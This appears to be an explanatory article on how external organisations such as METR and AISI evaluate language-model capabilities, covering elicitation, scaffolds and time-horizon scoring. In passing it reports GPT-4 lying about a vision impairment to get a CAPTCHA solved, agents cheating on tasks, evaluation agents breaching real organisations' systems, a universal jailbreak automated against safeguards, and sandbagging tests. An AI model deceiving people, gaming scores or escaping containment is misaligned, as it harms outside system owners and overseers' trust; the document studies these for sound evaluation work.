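# Eliciting the capabilities of language models: task-based evaluation by external organisations

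## What an external capability evaluation is

In an external capability evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests what an AI model can do. The evaluator sets the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system or training a small neural network, and counts how many it completes. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these evaluations, often in the last weeks before a developer releases a model. Their findings help developers and governments judge whether the model could do serious harm or help somebody else do it. Failures are hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it poor tools or too little computing power, or tested the wrong version.

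### One evaluation from start to finish

In November 2025 METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. Such a model is a neural network that produces text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes the usual way to train one. Developers first train the network to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, then fine-tune it (train it further on additional data) so that it produces answers people prefer.

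For the evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to the model through its API under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. OpenAI also assured METR, among other things, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance. METR assumed these assurances were true without verifying them, and published a summary of them.

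METR then picked 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety came from HCAST, a set of 189 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, AI research and general reasoning. The rest came from RE-Bench, a set of research problems that require experiments, and from a suite of much shorter software tasks. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early report by the team that is now METR, defined a task by four sets of instructions. One is for the model, and the other three tell a human how to prepare the computer, how to simulate anything that must not touch the real world, and what counts as completing the task.

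A model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, a program that turns the text into actions. In the cycle Kinniment and colleagues described, the scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning and then its next action, such as a terminal command. The scaffold executes the command on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), adds the command and its outcome to what the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. The model and the scaffold together make an agent. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, and it ends when the agent submits an answer or when the evaluator's stopping conditions apply, for example because the agent is stuck in a loop.

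Evaluators measure the budget for a run in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest allowance until then, partly because its scaffold used more tokens per action with OpenAI's interface. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out whatever ability a model has. It includes choosing the budget, prompts, tools and scaffold, and can include fine-tuning by the evaluator. Most of this work should be done on practice tasks, before the actual test. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said in a 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that a benchmark is usually just a dataset, whereas an evaluation is more like a protocol. In her description, the evaluator runs the agent on a development set of tasks, removes the spurious failures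 (those that a small, general fix would cure), and only then runs it on the test set, watching for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AISI, explains that the two sets are kept separate because tuning the agent on the same tasks used to score it can lead an evaluator to overestimate the model.

METR also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two other scaffolds. The model seemed to do worse in both than in METR's main scaffold, though METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. One was a simple scaffold that automatically preserves the relevant context during a long run, and METR had iterated on it much less than on its main one. The other was OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, where the model did significantly worse. METR suspects that Codex suits slightly different workflows from the ones METR's tasks need.

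The main result was a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR estimated from a fitted curve that the agent would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The model's predecessor, GPT-5, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

METR's staff then read through many failed runs from a slightly earlier version of the model and found both real failures and tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Dropping seven problematic tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. They also looked for runs in which the agent had cheated to get its score, and marked clear cases as failures. Counting those as successes would have given an estimate of 3 hours 50 minutes. They looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning and found none, but acknowledged that this evidence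 was weak.

METR concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental step beyond GPT-5. The conclusion covered only two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that acquires resources and evades shutdown. The score alone was not enough to support this conclusion, and METR also relied on the trend across earlier models, experience of how agents perform outside tests, and OpenAI's unverified assurances.

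### What kind of claim a result supports

An identical score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May of that year, contains a useful division of the claims into three kinds, each with its own demands on the setup. (OpenAI writes "harness" for what is here a scaffold.)

To claim that a system can do a certain kind of work when somebody tries hard to get it to, an evaluator needs the strongest credible elicitation, meaning the scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves the relevant context during a long run. An evaluator who left compaction out would have underestimated the model's ability. OpenAI treats such an underestimate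 as a measurement failure if the evaluator could have avoided it. That seems right for this kind of claim, because an evaluator who makes too little effort to elicit an ability may miss it.

To claim that one system outperforms another, an evaluator needs to hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same scaffold for both, or a small set of scaffolds chosen in advance. Otherwise, a higher score could be due to the scaffold rather than the model. OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon work as an example of a sound fixed setup. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup. A fixed setup may leave out features that help a particular model and so understate what that model can do.

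Claims about safeguards concern the protections around a model, such as training to refuse certain requests, filters and monitors. The evaluator plays the attacker and should mount the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, because a test that uses only simple prompting can show at most that the safeguards resist simple prompting. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking requests, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a custom scaffold that reapplied the pattern at each turn.

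The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation falls into two of these categories. OpenAI presents METR's setup as an example to follow when comparing models, but METR used the result to argue about how capable OpenAI's systems might become, which is a claim about ability. That is why METR also checked the other scaffolds and the broken tasks. Without those checks, it would have been using a figure suited to ranking models as an estimate of how much they can do.

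A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. A model might be able to write a convincing phishing email and still refuse to write one. Kinniment and colleagues stated that they were measuring ability. When a model answered that it could not complete a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan and let the model continue from there. They did this ten times in one phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. In a test of tendencies, the same edit would remove the behaviour being studied, which is the refusal.

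Apollo's work on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in the playbook, included a test for a tendency to underperform on purpose. Apollo put the model in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities from it or block its deployment. The model still answered correctly. OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test tendencies in general, but it notes that a scaffold that supports longer work may also change the unintended behaviour an evaluator has to look for.

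Audits of a company's practices are different again because they examine the developer. OpenAI reserves the word "assessment" for a broader judgement that may draw on documents and interviews as well as tests. METR has moved partly in this direction. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes ways to analyse a developer's internal incidents and to work out whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected. Coding tasks alone cannot answer the second question, because the answer depends on the company's monitoring as much as on the agents' skill.

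### From ARC Evals to government institutes

The practice developed around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Before the release, OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. To find out whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously and acquire resources, ARC put it in a simple scaffold that could execute code and delegate work to copies of the model. ARC then investigated whether this agent, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

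In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution. Across all the tasks, though, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* cautions that ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. A reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the final version. Much of the later argument about elicitation already appears in this caveat.

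The 2023 report by Kinniment and colleagues made the exercise more methodical. The team built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and tested them on twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to phishing a real student, who had consented. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, the agent took more than a hundred actions and drafted a plausible email, but it had researched the wrong person, someone with the same name as the target. The team judged that its agents were far from able to survive and spread on their own. It also said that the tests did not set an upper limit on the risk from the underlying models, since someone else might fine-tune the models or write a better scaffold.

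ARC Evals left ARC in December 2023 to become METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Governments had entered the field that November, when the United Kingdom and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute around the time Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June and changed its name again in October 2026.

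US AISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release. They warned that their findings were partial and preliminary, and that nobody should take them as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Access has changed a good deal since ARC's first attempt. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model and a second version it calls "railfree", which presumably had some of the usual safeguards removed. OpenAI also supplied the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold.

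### Who evaluates, and why outsiders do it

The field is still small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from September 2026. They tend to specialise:

- METR concentrates on autonomy, meaning how much an agent can do without human help, and on AI's ability to speed up AI research. By late September 2026 its public list held fifteen evaluation reports, twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The other three dealt with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.
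- AISI has tested for help with chemical and biological weapons, for offensive hacking, for autonomy, for effects on people and society such as manipulation, and for the strength of safeguards.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests knowledge and skill in biology. It evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before the public release.
- Apollo Research looks for deception and deliberate underperformance, and so works as much on tendencies as on abilities.

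Developers evaluate their own models, which they know better than any outsider can, but AISI gives several reasons for external evaluation. The plainest is verification. A company has an interest in the results of its own tests, because a low score on a test of dangerous ability makes a release easier to defend. An outside evaluator without that interest can check the company's claims. It can also choose which risks to test, which may matter more, because evaluators don't find problems in areas they decide not to test. How free real evaluators are of such interests is debatable, because they depend on the companies for access.

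AISI's other main reason is that good tests require specialist knowledge. An evaluator testing whether a model can help with a weapon or a cyberattack has to understand how an attacker would proceed and where they would get stuck. Some of that information is highly sensitive, and a government body can use it when a company often cannot. Specialists also think of probes that a developer's own staff would miss. And a government that runs its own tests learns early about coming capabilities, without relying on what companies choose to publish.

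AISI argues for external evaluation and is itself an evaluator, but it thinks the science is too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe. It also wants to work closely with developers. Its requirements for a good evaluation include regular technical discussions with the developer's staff, before and during testing, about how to elicit the model's abilities and what the company's internal tests have found.

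## Designing tasks and turning runs into a score

### From a threat to a task

Evaluators start from a threat model, which describes who might cause a catastrophe and how, because they cannot let an AI attempt one to see whether it would succeed. They look for the steps that would be hard enough to stop an attempt, then write tasks that require the same skills.

In an example protocol from 2024, METR worked through this for autonomous AI, meaning an agent that could carry out a serious harmful project from start to finish without human help. The AI need not have escaped or formed its own goals, since a thief could steal the model and instruct it to do damage. Either way, the agent would need somewhere to run, and METR had begun to investigate what abilities an AI would need to acquire, pay for and maintain its own GPUs (the chips that run AI models) at scale. One way to get the money is fraud.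 METR could not let a model defraud people, but it could ask one to make a phishing site with a plausible domain, login page and email, a task that takes a person between one and four hours.

The phishing site is a proxy for the fraud. It harms nobody as long as it stays in the test environment, it costs little to run, and a person can score it by looking at what the agent built. METR lists much the same constraints on realistic tasks: law and ethics, spending on computation, and the human oversight a task needs. METR wanted a small team to be able to complete the whole protocol in about a month with a few million dollars.

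A proxy also leaves out parts of the real task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, lists how its tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which rules out most questions of judgement. No other agents compete or cooperate with the one under test. Resources are seldom tight, a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and the environment hardly changes unless the agent changes it. Most of these differences make the proxy easier than real work, so a failure is more informative than a success. An agent that cannot build a phishing site, even after serious elicitation, is unlikely to manage the whole fraud, but one that can build the site might still get stuck when a bank freezes its account. Evaluators can make a proxy more realistic by joining several steps into one exercise, as AISI does in its practice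 range for network attacks.

METR wrote its 2024 tasks to test for only one threat, dangerous autonomous models. It warned that the tasks would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using computers, or one that helped people make a biological weapon by giving them advice. METR put autonomy first because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be fairly general, at least in what they could do on a computer.

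### Timing people on the same tasks

To turn results into a score, METR measures each task's difficulty by the time a skilled person takes to complete it. Time is fairly objective, and it can be used to compare the cost of people and models. It should also track difficulty if models fail mainly through occasional errors, because a longer task gives them more chances to make one. But METR conceded in 2024 that human hours are not a great measure of how hard a task is for a model.

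The times come from baseliners, professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience, whom METR pays to attempt the tasks. They work in the same computer environment as the agents while METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The geometric mean predicted the models' results better than the arithmetic mean.

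Leaving out the failed attempts probably makes the recorded times too short, because the people who gave up might have needed much longer. On the long tasks, often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. Kwa and colleagues dropped the failures anyway because many of them had little to do with difficulty. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving to a task where they expected to earn more. When the team calculated a time horizon for the baselines in the same way as for a model, the result was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. The team considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

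Random error has the opposite effect on the longest tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts 80% of single attempts within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. With that much noise, METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. One rough correction lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

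Baseliners also start each task without background knowledge, which makes them much slower. Kwa and colleagues asked some of them to fix real issues in one of METR's own software projects, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a baseliner 81. The agents succeeded about as often as the baseliners' times would have predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A two-hour task in METR's suite therefore takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, and much less for somebody who already knows the project.

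Measured human times are scarcest for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, while the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured times, and METR estimated the rest. The strongest agents' scores depend most on these long tasks, because those agents already succeed at most of the shorter ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded suite nearly saturated, and METR now labels horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

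### Scoring a run, and tasks that turn out to be broken

Each HCAST task comes with a scoring program that returns a number between 0 and 1. If a task allows intermediate scores, METR sets a threshold to decide whether a run counts as a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, for instance, the original threshold was the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

People can instead read what the agent produced. Kwa and colleagues tried this on the issues from METR's own project, where maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's. A solution got 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, 0.75 if it had only blemishes, and 1 if the maintainer could accept it as it stood. Different maintainers graded very consistently, with correlations of 88% to 91%, compared with only 50% to 60% for contractors. So manual scoring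 can be reliable, but only if the graders know the work. The maintainers took about three and a half minutes per run. At that rate, a maintainer would need nearly 60 hours to grade the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation, and most of METR's tasks are longer than these were.

Automatic scoring has its own errors. When METR rebuilt its suite for *Time Horizon 1.1*, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised 53 others, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring program was wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains two ways that tasks taken from open-source projects can be faulty. Contributors wrote the original tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other working solutions. The problem descriptions came from long discussions between contributors and may leave out something the tests require.

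Tests that are too strict lower scores and tasks that are easy to cheat on raise them, but these errors do not reliably cancel. Changing the tasks also changed the results a good deal. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from the published 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only slightly to its new testing software.

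Evaluators can quickly check for broken tasks by looking at an agent's results on easy tasks. In its 2024 protocol, METR expects success rates to approach 100% as tasks get shorter, so if an agent often fails at two-minute tasks, there is probably a defect in the task, the scaffold or the elicitation.

### Practice tasks, secret tasks and contamination

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR launches six independent runs of every task in the larger test set after it finishes elicitation on the development set. This takes about a day in theory but at least one to two weeks in practice, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to review the runs that look like cheating.

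Keeping the two sets apart protects against tuning the agent to the test, but not against contamination, which happens when test tasks or their solutions get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. When it tests an openly available model, it looks for a hosting company that retains no data.

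In March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks to check whether those tasks were distorting its results. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which the previous model, Opus 4.5, had always failed.

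METR doubts that the drop is due to contamination, although it looks that way. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. RE-Bench rewards optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on optimisation problems elsewhere. Those results are better evidence than Anthropic's assurance. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon near the top of the suite. Removing the public tasks cannot show whether a model has memorised RE-Bench or is good at that kind of work.

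Keeping the test tasks secret also would not stop a developer from deliberately getting a low score, because a model with poor elicitation does badly on almost any long autonomous task. In 2024 METR therefore gave secret tasks lower priority than checking that somebody had made a real effort at elicitation.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

Agents work inside virtual machines to contain their actions, but complete isolation conflicts with realism. Some of METR's tasks rely on information from the internet, as a programmer's work does. A hacking exercise also gives the agent the tools and instructions to break into systems, so if a setting is wrong, the agent may follow its instructions and attack a real system instead of the practice one.

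This happened at two leading developers in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a hacking evaluation. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

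Poor isolation mainly endangers the owners of the real systems, but it also makes the measurement less reliable, because an agent that has reached the internet may have found answers or help that the task was meant to exclude. While external testing is paused, nobody outside the company is checking the ability that caused the problem.

### METR's 2024 score

The 2024 protocol sorts tasks into levels, where level $L$ holds tasks that take a person between $4^L$ and $4^{L+1}$ minutes. The evaluator averages an agent's repeated runs on each task, then averages the tasks within each level, and adds up the level averages. This gives every level the same weight however many tasks it has. If the score were a plain percentage of successes, adding easy tasks to the suite would make every model look better.

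METR illustrated the method with invented success rates. Two of its examples are below, with the time ranges rounded.

| Level | Human time | A task at this level | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Very quick research question | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Small debugging problem | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Fix a problem with a Linux server | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Make a plausible phishing site | 0.5 | 0.5 |
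| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Turn a network into a botnet | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Sum** | | | **3.34** | **3.7** |
| **Horizon** | | | **1.7 hours** | **2.8 hours** |

Agent A's success rates add up to 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34. The formula for converting the sum into hours is

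$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}$$

where $L$ is now the sum. Since $4^{3.34}$ is about 102 minutes, agent A's horizon is about 1.7 hours. An agent that completed every task in levels 0 to 2 and nothing above would score exactly 3, or 64 minutes, which is where level 3 begins. Agent A fails some tasks below its horizon and completes some above it, and the two balance.

Agent B gets the higher score although it fails three out of ten tasks that take a person several minutes. METR advises treating such a profile as a warning that something is wrong and the total is misleading. The formula adds the levels without regard to their order, so an agent can make up for failures on easy tasks with successes on very hard ones. Level 6 made this worse, because the top two levels contained only one or two tasks.

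Whether to average the runs also depends on the threat. METR agreed that a different score would be better for something like building a weapon, where one success is enough. But most of its tasks were routine jobs that an agent would have to do repeatedly to gather resources and avoid shutdown. An agent that succeeds at each of them 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing dozens in a row. On this scale, METR thought an agent with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and it did not feel able to defend a less cautious threshold.

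### The current time horizon

The time horizon that METR reports today comes from a curve instead of a sum. The curve gives the probability that an agent succeeds at a task as a function of how long the task takes a person. If $t$ is that time and $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, the formula in the paper by Kwa and colleagues is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The probability $p$ falls as tasks get longer, and the slope $\beta$ determines how sharply. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the log-odds of success as much as going from 10 hours to 20.

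The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed four times out of five. Setting $p$ to 0.8 means that $e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}$ has to equal one quarter. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task doubles in length. The formula uses natural logarithms, so $\beta$ is 0.6 divided by $\ln 2$, or about 0.87, and the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. Using 0.6 as $\beta$ would wrongly give 24 minutes. The fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which is a large drop for anyone who needs the work done reliably.

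METR fits the curve separately for each model, choosing the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, into families and gives each task in a family of $n$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. It computes the confidence interval by randomly resampling families, tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time.

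Failing very short tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. Strong models occasionally fail such tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which extends it towards longer tasks. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results in March 2026 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Until that month, a mistake in METR's fitting had also made the curves too shallow, and correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%.

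Those effects are smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite, which is often a factor of two in either direction. More attempts at the existing tasks would do little to reduce that uncertainty. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon describes a mixture of tasks, most of which the model either nearly always completes or nearly always fails.

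In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the assumption behind time horizons, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The two Berkeley statisticians reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They fitted flexible curves relating human time to difficulty and used them to predict results on held-out tasks. The curves did better than a straight line on all twelve measures. Human time predicted difficulty well across the whole range of tasks, but hardly at all among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

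The way METR times people may partly explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of baseliners on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer. This adds to the recorded time without making the task much harder for a model. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. But they warn that the same relation may not hold for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

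### What the scores predict

A high score should mean that an agent can do useful or dangerous things outside the test, and METR has checked whether this holds for software. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scores with a holistic judgement of whether a project could accept the agent's code without substantial extra work. METR had people examine the code from one randomly chosen run per task for missing functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation and similar faults. According to the forum post *METR research update*, the study covered 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes.

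A larger study followed in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which developers often report scores. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of three of the projects in the set reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests. This figure allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

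METR does not present this as a basic limit on what the agents can do. A human contributor would hear the maintainer's objections and try again, but the agents had no chance to do so. An automatic score can therefore overstate how useful an agent is when people use it without further help, though the same agent might do much better with feedback. The finding is even less relevant to dangerous abilities, because many of the faults METR's graders looked for, such as missing documentation and bad formatting, would not stop malicious software from working.

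Agents seem to struggle with messy surroundings more generally. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, even when the tasks took people equally long, but their performance on them was improving at a similar rate. This suggests that METR's scores are better evidence of how fast agents improve than of what they can do in a workplace today. Outside software, even the link between human time and success may not hold. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak correlation between the two on tasks that involved understanding videos.

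In biology, the best evidence comes from people doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from language models and the others with only the internet. The models had scored well on written biology tests, but about 5% of the group using them completed the core series, compared with 7% of the other group, which was not a significant difference. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and newer models have since overtaken the mid-2025 ones it tested. Still, the trial shows that a high score on written questions is poor evidence that a model can get a beginner through practical work.

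Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, messy task in a real setting and people study closely what it did. Because these evaluations need no scoring program, they can include the judgement and dealings with other people that METR's tasks leave out. They are much less useful than time horizons for comparing models, since a few runs cannot yield a reliable success rate and the setting will have changed by the time the next model arrives. They also deliberately put the agent in contact with real systems. That is acceptable for publishing an app or running a small business, but an evaluator who wants to measure hacking ability still has to build a closed environment and accept a less realistic test.

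## Which failures count against the model

A success rate counts every failed run the same way, whether the agent misunderstood the mathematics or refused to begin. Anyone measuring what the model can do has to decide which failures count against it, based on what they mean by "can".

### Three meanings of "can"

An evaluator might use "capability" to mean what the model does as the developer supplied it, what it could do after a moderate amount of improvement, or what it could do after unlimited effort. Suppose an agent fails three runs. In the first, the model refuses to write a practice phishing email. In the second, a bug in the scaffold cuts off half the instructions before they reach the model. In the third, the model lacks a skill that it could learn from a thousand examples.

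If "can" refers to the model as supplied, the model cannot write the email and lacks the skill. It is less clear whether the failure caused by missing instructions counts against the model, because the model never saw the whole task. But if the developer ships that scaffold with the model, customers will run into the same failure. This meaning of "can" suits a customer who plans to use the product unchanged.

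An evaluator who asked what unlimited effort could achieve would rule out very little, because all three failures would disappear, and so would most others. Beth Barnes told Filan that she would feel surer of a model's limits if even fine-tuning could not teach it to make some decision that a dangerous task clearly requires, such as when to abandon a strategy. But she said that in most cases a model does comparably to people once it has a reasonably large set of examples.

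METR's elicitation guidelines, part of the same set of resources as its 2024 example protocol, use moderate improvement as the standard. By this standard the refusal and the missing instructions do not count, because anyone could fix them easily. The missing skill is harder to classify. METR does not say how many examples are moderate, and considers instead how widely a fix would help. If the thousand examples taught the model to check its answers before submitting them, they would help on almost any task, and METR would not count the failure. If they taught the model one branch of chemistry, METR would normally count it, unless the evaluator had already taught the model that subject while working on the practice tasks.

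METR gives three reasons for this choice:

- Somebody may modify the model. A thief or an employee of the developer could fine-tune it, and so could anyone at all if the developer published it.
- Users who cannot fine-tune the model can still try a great many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put a limit on what they might achieve.
- A developer could adjust a model so that it fails the evaluator's particular tasks but keeps most of the dangerous ability. This is harder to get away with when the evaluator works actively on elicitation.

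Theft matters less if the developer guards the model well, but inventive users and dishonest developers remain a concern. METR also wanted to limit the work an evaluation requires. METR (2024) described the protocol as an attempt "to avoid being overly conservative", and METR does not expect an evaluator to make every improvement that others might make later. The evaluator does some basic work, looks at the remaining failures, and estimates which ones a little more work would fix.

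Moderate improvement would be a poor standard if the public regularly got far more out of a model than its evaluators had. When METR's staff tested GPT-4 before its release, they forecast how often people would get it to do things that had seemed beyond it. According to Barnes, this happened less often than they expected. GPT-4 improved a good deal, mostly because OpenAI kept training it. Nobody found a single trick that transformed it, though Barnes had not ruled out that one existed.

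### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that a failure counts against a model only if the model tried to do the task. They adapt an old philosophical analysis of human ability, in which a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the method for choosing the model's next word and the scaffold. A model counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, so the account does not depend on whether models have intentions.

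Harding and Sharadin propose a test of whether a model's answers show that it has a capability. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, but not when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model told to answer 57 to everything would not change its answer when the numbers change. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might change its answer when only the wording changes. Both could get the sum right without showing that they can add. Evaluators can therefore also use the test to identify undeserved successes, such as answers memorised from training data.

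On this account, the evaluator discards the refusal because the model's output was not directed at writing the email. The missing instructions are a bad background condition, which the evaluator can replace with a better one. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so strictly speaking the original lacks the skill that takes a thousand examples. But they accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the ability was already there, and they suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computation required. METR has less need to settle whether the fine-tuned model is the same model, because a thief could do just as much harm with it either way.

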